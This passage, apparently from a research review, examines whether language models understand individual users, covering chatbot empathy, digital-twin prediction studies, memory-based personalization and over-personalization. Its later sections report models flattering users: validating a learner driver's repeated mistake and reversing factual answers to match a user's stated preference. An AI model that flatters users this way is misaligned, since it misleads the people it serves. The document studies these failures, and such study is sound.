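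The chatbot did better than the human therapists at communicating empathy and validating feelings. It did worse at identifying a client's key beliefs, guiding the client towards new insights and adapting its methods to the individual. One would expect this pattern from a model that is better at expressing understanding than at working out what is different about a particular client.

The comparison is indirect, however. The human therapists had different clients and raters, the chatbot's raters knew they were scoring an AI, and the scale was designed for recordings in which raters can hear the therapist's voice. But it is hard to see why these problems would raise the scores for empathy and lower the scores for adapting to the individual.

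Scholich and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots validate and reassure people, but rely on generic interventions and give too much directive advice without asking enough first. Users can notice that a chatbot's replies are generic and still like it. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, a trial of a chatbot for relationship problems, users rated their working relationship with the chatbot at 4.75 out of 6, although they found its replies somewhat generic and repetitive. Harris and Greene's students similarly rated sketches as highly accurate even though they did not find them very individual.

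### Feeling heard as a benefit in itself

One reply is that feeling heard is good for people, whatever produces the feeling, so a generic message that calms the driver has still helped her. The Washington Times (2026) describes a trial of 995 distressed students in which those who talked to an AI system called Kai reported less depression and anxiety than those in group therapy or on a waiting list. The trial does not show that feeling heard caused the improvement, but it suggests that a chatbot can be useful without matching a good therapist's insight.

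Still, studies that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite found that people rate the same message as less empathic if they believe an AI wrote it. In the older research on personality sketches, by contrast, people accepted a computer's description about as readily as a person's. This is probably because a description only has to be accurate, whereas people want empathy to come from someone who cares.

Validation can also do harm when it is wrong, and a chatbot that validates everyone in the same way will sometimes validate a mistake. Groh's example is a chatbot that tells someone, "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you." A learner who has failed the driving test three times for the same mistake at junctions might feel much better after reading that, and then fail a fourth time. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that harmful flattery and helpful empathy can look alike in writing,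 and that the context distinguishes them.

Feeling heard is also a poor reason to trust a chatbot's advice. A message that comforts the driver may contain nothing specific to her, so her relief is not evidence that the chatbot knows whether she should book another test or take a break. Forer's students made a similar mistake when they concluded that the questionnaire worked because of a sketch that would have fitted almost anyone.

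## Can models predict how one person differs from others?

A user's feeling that a chatbot understands her is weak evidence that it does, but researchers can check a model's predictions against answers she has already given. For this they often build a "digital twin", a language model that receives data about one person and answers new questions as that person. The data might be survey answers, an interview transcript or social media posts. Most researchers put it in the prompt, so a single model can imitate a thousand people in turn.

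### What a fair test needs

A model can predict many answers without any data about the person. Researchers therefore need a no-data baseline, in which the same model answers the questions with an empty profile. They also need a demographics-only baseline, in which the profile contains only facts such as age, education and political party. If a twin built from hundreds of a person's answers does no better than the demographics-only baseline, the extra data has added nothing beyond what the model could predict from the person's demographic group.

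Another control is to give the model somebody else's profile. If a twin built from Tom's data predicts Maya's answers as well as her own twin does, her twin's accuracy doesn't depend on anything that sets her apart from Tom. Lewis and colleagues used the same idea when they scored guesses about one new mother against another mother's thoughts.

For a single question, the correlation between predicted and real answers across people shows whether those predicted to give higher answers did so. A generic predictor scores zero on this measure. Many papers instead report a profile correlation, which compares one person's predicted and real answers across many questions, and a generic predictor can score well on it.

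*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why accuracy can miss what correlation detects. Two people with similar demographics rate how much they feel a lack of control, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. Accuracy here is 1 minus the error divided by the scale's range, so a prediction that is one point off scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The last row of the table adds the control with swapped profiles.

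| Prediction | Person who answered 2 | Person who answered 4 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From demographics | 3 | 3 | 0.83 |
| From full personal data | 3 | 5 | 0.83 |
| From each other's personal data | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |

Predictions from the full data put the two people in the right order, but they are no more accurate because both are still one point off. Swapping the profiles reveals the difference, because it lowers the accuracy of the full twins but would leave the demographic predictions unchanged. This check is closely related to the correlation. If people receive one another's profiles at random, the average squared error rises by twice the covariance between predictions and answers, which is zero whenever the correlation is zero.

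Researchers need to report results for unusual people separately, because a predictor can score well on average while being wrong about nearly everyone who is far from typical. They also need to know how consistent people are, so they ask them the same questions again, usually a couple of weeks later. If people repeat only 80% of their answers, it would be unreasonable to expect a model of them to match 100%.

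This retest figure is a useful ceiling but not a strict one, because a twin can exceed it. Suppose a woman chooses answer A 80% of the time and B otherwise, independently on each occasion. Her answers on two occasions will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a twin that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues built GPT-4.1 twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and demographics. They then invited these people to take part in 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, online privacy and sharing news. In total, 1,784 people took part, and the studies measured 164 outcomes. The twins answered the same study questions.

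| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers did not reliably improve its accuracy over giving it 14 demographic facts, and improved it by only 0.014 over an empty profile. Random answers scored 0.629 because the measure gives partial credit for near misses. The correlations show that personal data did help the model tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Even without personal data, the correlation was 0.080, because some people saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied with the version.

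Some results were better than the average. On the question about lack of control, full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Correlations were generally higher for outcomes involving social conflict or personality and lower for political ones. They were also lower where one answer was more socially desirable.

Peng and colleagues consider the twins too similar to one another. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did. This is a defect for simulating a population, but not necessarily for predicting each person, because predictions based on weak evidence should be pulled toward the average (shrinkage).

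Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but none produced a large improvement. The highest correlation in any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 set to choose words less randomly.

### People with unusual traits

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models simulated people who score very high or very low on a personality trait. The researchers gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them answer a 60-question personality questionnaire as each person. The questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the models' scores with those from a personality test the people had taken themselves.

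GPT-4's average error on openness was 0.50 points when it read the posts and answered one question at a time, and 0.58 without the posts. Two small open models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, reached 0.47 without any posts. Drawing a score at random from a large survey of internet users gave an error of 0.68, so all three models beat a random draw without reading anything the person had posted.

| People, by their real openness score | GPT-4's average error with posts |
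|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | about 1.1 |
| Middle half | about 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | about 0.2 |

A model that gave everyone a high score would produce much the same pattern, because half of these people scored 4.25 or more. GPT-4 was least accurate for the least open quarter, where a personal prediction would have been most informative, and it did worse there than the random draw.

The posts did help in some cases. Llama's error on agreeableness fell from 1.33 to 0.68 when it completed the whole questionnaire at once. Part of that drop could come from correcting a poor default, since 1.33 is a very large error. GPT-4's predictions of agreeableness are better evidence, because the posts seemed to improve them in more than one part of the range.

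More text did not reliably help either. Di Cursi and colleagues took the six people with the longest texts and gave GPT-4 progressively more of each person's text. Its errors sometimes fell, sometimes stayed level and sometimes rose. Six people are too few to show how much text is enough, and Facebook posts may reveal little about some traits, no matter how many posts there are.

The researchers also gave the models each person's real trait scores instead of posts. GPT-4 then answered the questionnaire fairly faithfully for people with low, middling and high scores on extraversion and neuroticism, and somewhat less so on the other traits. The smaller models often gave near-average answers even when the prompt stated that the person was not average. They therefore had trouble using a trait they had been given, as well as inferring one from someone's writing, much as models in SimpleToM failed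 to use what they had inferred about Mary.

All of these models are old. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the others have only seven or eight billion parameters. Di Cursi and colleagues acknowledge that newer models may do better, especially with long texts and explicit profiles. Their results are best read as showing that a low average error can hide poor predictions for unusual people, not as an estimate of what models can do in late 2026.

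### Two-hour interviews

The most favourable evidence comes from people who described their lives at length. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their childhoods, families, work, health, money and politics, and followed up on their answers. The participants also completed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with a Big Five personality questionnaire and several games with real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

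Park and colleagues first ran the twins on GPT-4o, then on Claude Opus 5.5 in a 2026 revision. Their headline measure, normalised accuracy, divides a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency on the retest. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) quotes the GPT-4o figures as 0.83 with the interview, 0.86 with the interview and survey answers, and 0.74 with demographics alone. The revised paper reports 0.71 for demographics alone.

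Normalising accounts for people's inconsistency, but it also makes generic answers look better. Always choosing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers, so the most common answer gets a normalised score of about 0.75 (59.3 / 79.5). The last column of the table therefore uses a stricter scale, on which the most common answer counts as 0% and the retest as 100%.

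| Prediction | Raw accuracy | Normalised | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, demographics | 56.2% | 0.71 | −15% |
| GPT-4o, interview | 65.6% | 0.83 | 31% |
| GPT-4o, interview and survey | 68.3% | 0.86 | 45% |
| Opus 5.5, demographics | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Opus 5.5, interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
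| Person's own retest | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

GPT-4o's score of 0.83 is less than a third of the way from a generic answer to the person's own consistency. The interviews still clearly helped, and they helped the newer model more. The generic-answer baseline is also slightly inflated, because it uses the sample's own answers. The most common answers in the public 2022 survey were right 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions that appear in both surveys.

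Twins built from demographics alone gave the same answer as a model with no personal data 75% of the time, but the same answer as the real person only 61% of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers matched that model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The richer data also reduced the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, the same as the gap in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers.

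Participants sometimes gave the answer to a survey question while talking about something else in the interview, but more often the model had to infer it. For example, when a participant said she was enrolled in school, the model predicted that she had no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten. They had removed 27 survey questions that overlapped too closely with interview questions. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when they randomly removed 80% of each transcript, so much less than two hours of interview would be enough.

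A conventional statistical program that combined many decision trees did as well as the best twins, predicting 72.6% of answers correctly. It learned from other participants' answers to each question, then predicted a new person's answer from her demographics and her other survey answers. The twins' result is impressive because they matched the program without seeing anyone's answers to the questions they were predicting. But the program doesn't model a person's beliefs or wants, so predicting how someone differs from others on a survey doesn't require a theory of mind. It can be enough to know which attitudes tend to go together.

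The personality results show why the type of correlation matters. Twins built from the interviews had a profile correlation of 0.83 on the Big Five, but the average correlation across people was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest. Even demographics gave a profile correlation of 0.73, but the average error was 0.65 points, the same as giving everyone the sample's average scores.

In the money games, adding the interview and survey answers to the prompt lowered the profile correlation from 0.56 to 0.45 but raised the correlation across people from 0.04 to 0.11. Profile correlation depends mostly on predicting which games lead people to give larger amounts, and demographics were enough for that. Neither kind of twin distinguished generous players from selfish ones well, since both correlations across people were far below the retest correlation of 0.44. No prompted twin had a smaller average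 error than a baseline that predicted the average choice for everyone.

Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They report that they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but made the revisions afterward.

### What kind of data helps

Park and colleagues' results look much better than those of Peng and colleagues, even though both had plenty of data about each person. Part of the gap comes from what the twins had to predict. A person's views on several political questions help a lot in predicting her view on another. Peng and colleagues' new studies measured things such as whether she would share a particular news article, which her answers to a personality questionnaire may do little to predict.

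Kinzinger and Hartmann's study fits this explanation. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. Each twin received up to 766 of the person's answers and predicted 183 others. Google's Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 0.788, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 had the highest correlation across people, 0.590. That correlation is about three times the one in Peng and colleagues' study, and both models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

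Kinzinger and Hartmann also ran one version of the Qwen 3 twins with an empty profile to see what the personal data contributed. Without a profile, accuracy was 0.65 to 0.66 and the correlation was zero. Adding demographics raised accuracy to 0.706 and the correlation to 0.265, and using all the data raised them to 0.762 and 0.504. The extra answers helped most on questions that the model tended to get wrong without a profile, where the obvious answer is wrong for many people. Between demographics and full data, accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points on the hardest third of questions and by 2.2 points on the easiest third, where it was already 88%.

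Kinzinger and Hartmann think their survey contains more information about individuals than the questions Peng and colleagues used. The kind of question probably matters too. Kinzinger and Hartmann chose the 183 questions at random from the same survey, and many concerned migration, housing, work and income. Only 3.8% were about attitudes, values or personality. A twin told that someone arrived from Syria in 2016 and rents a flat can predict many other facts about her life. That distinctive accuracy is useful, but it is closer to inferring her circumstances than to understanding how she thinks.

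Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested more directly whether the relevance of the personal data matters. Their twins predicted Big Five answers nearly as well from the most relevant data as from all of it, and occasionally better. They did much worse with demographics alone. On 17 reasoning and judgement tasks, by contrast, the twins were right about 68% to 72% of the time, but most correlations across people were below 0.30. For about half of the tasks, the correlation was no higher than random answers might produce. The profile correlations were again much higher.

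In these tasks, the twins often answered as a well-informed, careful person would. When asked about a vaccine that prevents more harm than it causes, about 45% of people typically refuse it, while the twins refused it 0.2% to 9.4% of the time, depending on the model. Two people who make different mistakes will have similar twins if neither twin makes mistakes.

Zhang and Ma also asked whether a twin's personality score means the same thing as a person's. If it does, each question should be about as strongly connected to its trait in the twins' answers as in people's. None of the comparisons met this standard. More than half of the questions differed, and the connection was often stronger for the twins. Park and colleagues similarly found that answers to different attitude questions were more closely related in the twins than in people. The twins' answers were too consistent, so the twin of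 an extravert who loves meetings but hates parties is likely to love both.

Zhang and Ma used data from some of the participants to correct the twins' average answer to each question. This largely removed the differences in average trait scores but hardly changed the correlations across people, so it did little to improve the twins' predictions of how one person differs from others.

For a chatbot, the most useful data may be a person's past reactions to similar messages. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 301 young adult smokers, who had each judged ten messages about quitting on five-point scales. Given a description of the smoker, including age, smoking habits and motivation to quit, models predicted the exact rating 24% to 39% of the time, and their agreement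 with the smokers was barely better than chance. When the models also saw how the same smoker had rated seven of the messages, the best ones predicted the exact rating for the other three 45% to 49% of the time.

Seven of a smoker's ratings improved the models' predictions more than 23 facts about the smoker did. But the ratings also show whether someone rates everything highly, and none of the simpler baselines used that information. Always predicting the smoker's most common rating might have worked nearly as well. Han and colleagues would need to compare the models with that baseline to show that the models had learned which messages suited a particular smoker.

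### What someone feels now

Survey answers and personality traits are fairly stable, but a chatbot often has to infer how a user feels at a given moment. Psychologists use the term "empathic accuracy" for the ability to infer what someone is thinking or feeling. They measure it by comparing the inference with the person's own report, as Lewis and colleagues did with the new mothers.

*Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) compared how accurately GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 127 students judged the emotions of people telling complex, emotional stories from their own lives. The models and some of the students had only transcripts. The other students watched the original videos, so they could also use faces, gestures and tone of voice. The models were at least as accurate as the students for both positive and negative emotions. Oded and colleagues conclude that words alone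 can be enough to judge emotions accurately, and that people may not make full use of them.

*Reading Between the Lines*, the preprint, describes the models' ability as "empathic accuracy", but the published article describes it as "accuracy in emotional-appraisal", which implies less about the process involved. Neither abstract divides the models' accuracy into a normative part and a distinctive part, so the headline result doesn't show how much of that accuracy came from knowing how people usually feel in such situations.

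A model that answered "sad" for everyone who had failed an exam could score higher than a student who recognised the few relieved people but misjudged some of the sad ones. Similarly, giving everyone the same tips suited more drivers than basing tips on guesses that were 60% accurate.

The models in the real study probably did better than that, because a transcript reveals much more about a person than her age or income does. A model has to read the story to know that it is about a funeral, but it can then answer with what most people feel at funerals. This is more specific than a guess about people in general, and it will often be right, but it still treats everyone who has been to a funeral alike. The students who watched the new mothers did much the same.

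A control like the one in that study would work here. Researchers could pair people who told similar stories and score the model's judgement of each person against the other's report. If accuracy hardly fell, most of it would be normative. Researchers could also check, for each emotion, whether the model gave higher ratings to people who felt it more strongly than others with similar stories. Empathic accuracy studies already collect the storytellers' own reports, so neither test would necessarily require new participants.

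Changing a transcript would test the models more directly. Suppose the learner driver who never wanted to drive says after failing the test, "I told Dad I was gutted, but I slept properly for the first time in weeks." A model that infers relief has probably used the second half of the sentence, since most people who fail a driving test are disappointed. If researchers changed that half to "and I haven't slept properly since", the model should infer distress instead. If it answered "disappointed" both times, it would be relying on what most people feel.

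## Does personal information make answers better for that person?

A chatbot could correctly infer that the learner driver is relieved to have failed and still write her a worse reply than it would have written to a stranger. For example, it might write three paragraphs about her father when she only wanted to know how to cancel her remaining lessons. To find out whether personal information improves answers, researchers can show people two answers to the same question, one written with the information and one without it, and ask which they prefer. This is a more direct test than predicting their questionnaire answers, though it does not show which answer would help them more in the end.

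### Two ways to give a model information about its user

Systems usually personalize answers by adding personal context to the model's input. Memory systems often store short notes from earlier conversations and retrieve those whose meaning is closest to the new message. A question about a presentation might bring up a note that the user works best around noon.

Developers can also train a personal component into the model, such as a few soft tokens. A model converts each token into a long list of numbers before processing it. A soft token is a list of this kind that matches no word and that training adjusts directly. Developers can learn a few soft tokens from a person's past ratings, then place them in front of everything she writes. The tokens can capture tastes she has never put into words, but she can't read or correct them as she could a written profile.

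Fine-tuning of this kind needs a different measure of a good answer. Ordinary RLHF uses a reward of the form

R(question, answer)

which gives an answer the same score whoever asked the question. A personal reward has a third input:

R(question, answer, user)

A reward with the third input can score tips above comfort for one learner driver and below comfort for another, even if they sent identical messages. The third input allows such differences but does not guarantee them. If a driver has rated only a handful of replies, a well-trained reward should score answers for her much as it would for anyone else, because so few ratings are weak evidence of her preferences.

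### The same question answered with and without memory

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to questions they had already asked ChatGPT. Each participant ran a prompt in their ChatGPT account to produce a list of their recent questions and a profile of their work, habits and tastes. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month. For each question, software retrieved nine notes from this material. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then answered the question twice, once with the notes and once without.

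The researchers also tested three kinds of instructions for using the notes. Conservative instructions told the model to use the notes only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, ordinary ones to use them where relevant and appropriate, and aggressive ones to bring in personal context whenever possible.

| Instructions | Preferred answer with memory | About the same | Preferred answer without |
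|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43.3% | 16.1% | 40.6% |
| Ordinary | 38.7% | 19.4% | 41.9% |
| Aggressive | 34.6% | 16.2% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 only | 44.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro only | 30.7% | 9.8% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 only | 48.1% | 15.4% | 36.5% |

With ordinary instructions, memory made no clear difference overall. The 3.2-point gap could easily be due to chance, even if all 821 judgements the researchers kept across all conditions had come from the ordinary one. The 14.7-point gap against aggressive personalisation is harder to attribute to chance.

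The overall result was nearly tied, but it also varied widely between models. People tended to prefer GPT-5.2's and Claude's answers with memory, but preferred Gemini's without it by almost two to one. Claude's figures are the least certain, since it wrote only 45 of the 291 pairs on which participants had a clear preference. Still, the value of memory seems to depend a lot on how a model uses it.

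Two of the examples show how memory can improve an answer or make it worse. One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting or over several evenings. Without memory, the model could only give general advice and ask what "them" meant. With a note about the Spider-Man trilogy, it recommended one film per night, and the participant slightly preferred this answer. Another participant had a presentation due the next afternoon and asked when to work on it. The answer with memory scheduled the main block for noon, because a note said the participant was most productive then. The participant much preferred the answer without memory, which planned the evening and the next morning as well. Neither participant gave a reason.

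From each participant's questions, an automatic evaluator chose 15 pairs of answers to show them, favouring pairs in which the notes had changed the answer most. The results so apply to answers that memory changed substantially, and do not show how often memory matters in everyday use. Participants knew that the answers differed in their use of memory, but not which was which.

Their judgements were not very consistent. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This is the agreement we would expect if each judgement matched a lasting preference 80% of the time. At that rate, a true split of 60% to 40% would appear as 56% to 44%. Such noise makes a real advantage look smaller, but would not by itself make an advantage for memory look like a disadvantage.

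Automatic judges chose answers written with memory much more often than people did. On the 291 pairs with a clear preference, participants chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, which was given the question, the notes and both answers, chose it 67.2% of the time. Skywork, a published reward model, chose it 81.1% of the time, but only 19.6% for the same answers when the researchers removed the notes from its input. A developer who tuned an assistant to score well with such judges would probably make it use personal details more than people want.

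The researchers then trained a reward function, R(question, answer, memory), on the participants' choices. It compares the two answers on features such as length and whether the notes justify each answer's assumptions about the user. It picked the preferred answer in 72.8% of the clear pairs for people whose choices were not in its training data. Always choosing the answer without memory would have been right 55.0% of the time, so an assistant could do better by using memory selectively.

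People were more likely to prefer the answer with memory if it had more headings or was longer than the other one. These two features had the most influence, and neither has anything to do with memory. The relevance of the notes came next. The reward weighs these features the same way for everyone, so it has learned a generic rule about when people like an answer to draw on their notes.

### Five days of relationship advice

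People might need more than one answer to benefit from an assistant that has information about them. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 participants talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day about their relationships, including how to set boundaries and plan a difficult conversation. One group's chatbot had a summary of a long questionnaire that the participant had filled in beforehand, another's had notes from the previous days' conversations, and a control group's had neither.

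Participants noticed the personalisation. At the end, they rated how well the chatbot knew them and how much it tailored its replies, and these ratings were 0.67 standard deviations higher in the notes group than in the control group, and 0.79 higher in the questionnaire group. But ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days.

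On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing than the control group to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the notes group and 0.41 in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a chatbot that seems to know them before they have built up any rapport. This cannot explain the notes group's result, because the chatbot had no earlier conversations to take notes from.

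However, the chatbots in both groups had the same instructions on how to personalise, as the researchers point out in a footnote. They were told to include personal details and make very few replies generic, which could easily produce awkward replies when the chatbot knows nothing about the person. The notes group is therefore an accidental control for the questionnaire group. Its shortfall was nearly as large, so the instructions probably explain most of the questionnaire group's shortfall too. A better test would give every group the same instructions and vary only the personal data.

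### Personal context against personal fine-tuning

Both of those experiments put personal information in the input. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with fine-tuning on people's own ratings. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries chatted with language models, rated the replies, and described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them tested four models without knowing which was which.

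The generic model was the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The prompted model was either the same model or the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Its prompt included each participant's demographic details and, for some participants, a summary that GPT-4o had written from their stated preferences, conversations and ratings. The pooled model was Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on all participants' 2023 ratings together. The individual model was trained on the same ratings but also had ten soft tokens for each participant.

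Each participant's soft tokens are a weighted mixture of components that all participants share. Training can therefore use everyone's ratings to learn how tastes differ, and needs a participant's own ratings only to learn her weights. It also produces a set of tokens for a generic user, which the model can use for new users.

Participants wrote a message, saw all four replies side by side and chose their favourite. They then continued all four conversations for at least two minutes before rating and ranking the models. They did this four times, once each on anything they liked, their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. They also said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model. The last two columns of the table show differences from the generic model.

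| Model | Favourite first reply | Odds ratio | Rating out of 100 | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

An odds ratio of 0.80 means that participants chose the prompted model about 80 times for every 100 times they chose the generic one, so adding personal context made the replies less popular. Outdated information is unlikely to be the reason, since 92% of participants agreed that the description they wrote in 2023 still reflected their preferences.

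Both fine-tuned models beat the generic one, but most of the gain did not depend on information about the individual. The pooled model, which had no such information, achieved about three quarters of the individual model's improvement in ratings. After the full conversations, participants did not reliably rank the individual model first more often than the pooled one.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that people from different countries may share many preferences about how a chatbot should reply. The pooled model may also have had an advantage because its training data included the participants' own ratings. People who ask about similar things may like similar replies, so if participants returned to the topics they had raised in 2023, the model could have inferred what suited them from the question alone.

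Length explains a good deal of these results. First replies averaged 262 characters for the prompted model, 306 for the generic model and 355 for the fine-tuned models, and every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being the favourite by 1.57. A rough calculation from these figures gives the prompted model an odds ratio of about 0.82 relative to the generic model, close to the actual 0.80, and the fine-tuned models about 1.25. The researchers' own analysis is consistent with this. After they adjusted for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to choose the prompted model, and the pooled model lost much of its advantage. The individual model still beat the generic one, so length doesn't fully explain its advantage.

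Kirk and colleagues did not include a model with someone else's soft tokens, so the small advantage over the pooled model could come partly from the extra trainable parameters rather than knowledge of the person.

The poor result for prompting may not apply to leading chatbots. Kirk and colleagues used small models and did not optimise the prompts, and they expect prompting to work better with stronger models. The memory experiment used much stronger models. Overall, personal context did about as well there as no context, though it seemed to help with two of the three models.

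### Why simulated users miss the point

Researchers often test personalisation on simulated users, which are language models playing people, because experiments with real people are slow and expensive. Kirk and colleagues checked this method by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographics, values and stated preferences.

As a group, the simulated users ranked the four models much as people did, but they usually failed to pick the favourite of the person they were playing. They picked correctly 40.1% of the time when they read that person's real conversations and 32.3% when they held their own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. The simulated users who read the real conversations also put the pooled model slightly ahead of the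 individual one, the reverse of people's order.

The simulated users therefore had good normative accuracy but little distinctive accuracy. They are useful for predicting which model most people will like, but poor for measuring how much personal information improves a model's answers for one person. Their rankings also depended heavily on the order of the models. When they held their own conversations, they ranked the model in the first position top 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position top 7.2% of the time. For people, these figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer simulation methods may do better.

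### Facts that models remember but do not use

Personal context can help only if the model uses it when it matters. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested this in *Know It, Act on It*, using 1,000 preferences from 50 invented users. In one example, a user asks a chatbot to polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy. In a later conversation, the user asks for a Thai dish, and the chatbot recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

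The researchers tested each preference in two ways. They checked whether the system remembered it with a question such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" They also made a request that called for the preference without mentioning it, such as planning a spring picnic. A language model judged whether the reply took more account of the preference than a reply from the same system without memory.

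When users had stated their preferences outright, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of them but used only 37.9% of those it recalled. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best of the 16 systems at using the preferences it recalled, used about two thirds of them. This resembles the SimpleToM result, in which models correctly answered that Mary could not see the mould but still predicted that she would report it.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni then looked for the causes of 722 such failures in Mem0, a memory system that extracts facts from conversations and passes them to a language model (here GPT-4o-mini). Giving the model the original conversation in which the preference appeared fixed 30.7% of the failures, so in those cases the system had not retrieved the right information. Stating the preference in a plain sentence fixed another 53.0%, which suggests that the model had trouble recognising it in the conversation. In the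 remaining 16.2%, the model did not follow the preference even when the prompt stated it directly.

GPT-4o-mini on its own, with the whole history in its input, was better at using preferences that fit a demographic stereotype than ones that went against it. The memory systems, most of which used the same model, showed the opposite pattern. If a user is typical, a model's answers can still seem personalized even when it overlooks what she has said, so preferences that go against the stereotype are a better test of whether it uses personal information.

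### Facts that models use when they should not

Models also make the opposite mistake of applying a preference where it doesn't fit. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help with falling asleep. An assistant with this preference in its memory may recommend fast tracks.

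The researchers asked people and models whether a stored preference should be ignored, should support the answer, or should dominate it. When the preference was irrelevant, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the prompt told the models to consider whether each preference applied. GPT-4.1 was right 96% of the time when the preference should dominate, so its main problem was recognising when a preference did not matter.

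Feng, Gan and colleagues suggest that a model should consider how the user would have worded the request if she had wanted each possible thing. They express this using Bayes' rule:

P(want | message, memory) ∝ P(message | want, memory) × P(want | memory)

Suppose this user's tastes suggest a 60% chance that she wants rhythmic music when she asks for music, and a 40% chance that she wants calm music. She would ask for help falling asleep half the time if she wanted calm music, but only 2% of the time if she wanted rhythmic music. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for calm music and 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012 for rhythmic music. If she asks for music to help her fall asleep, the chance that she wants calm music is therefore 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.012), or about 94%, even though she usually prefers rhythmic music.

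This calculation uses theory of mind, because it treats the message as something a person chose to say for a reason. The researchers report that a method based on it fixed nearly 80% of the bad replies they collected from a large commercial assistant.

Over-personalisation can do more than add an irrelevant remark. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions accompanied by a profile of the user, some of the user's past conversations, or both. It checked the answers for unnecessary personal references, missing useful options, and sycophancy.

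Without personal information, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87.4% of the options that would have been useful to users who asked it for advice. This fell to 66.4% when it had their past conversations and 34.2% when it had a profile of them. Part of the drop may reflect shorter, better focused replies, because the measure doesn't penalise useless options and so favours long lists. But the useful options it left out also depended on attributes such as gender and age. A profile can therefore make a model answer for the user's demographic group and overlook what would help that particular user.

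The results for sycophancy are more worrying. On questions where a model should have stayed neutral, the researchers reversed the preference in the user's profile, for example from favouring A to favouring B, and the answer reversed too in 94.8% of cases. These answers depend on the individual, but in the wrong way, because a user's preference doesn't change the best answer to a factual question.

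Profiles generally did more harm than past conversations. This may be partly because the profile was always in the input, whereas the software retrieved conversations only when it classified them as necessary. A language model assigned most of the scores, although human annotators agreed with 84% to 90% of a sample of its judgements. The researchers also chose questions that a model could answer without personal information, so the test was designed to find the harms of personalisation, not its benefits.

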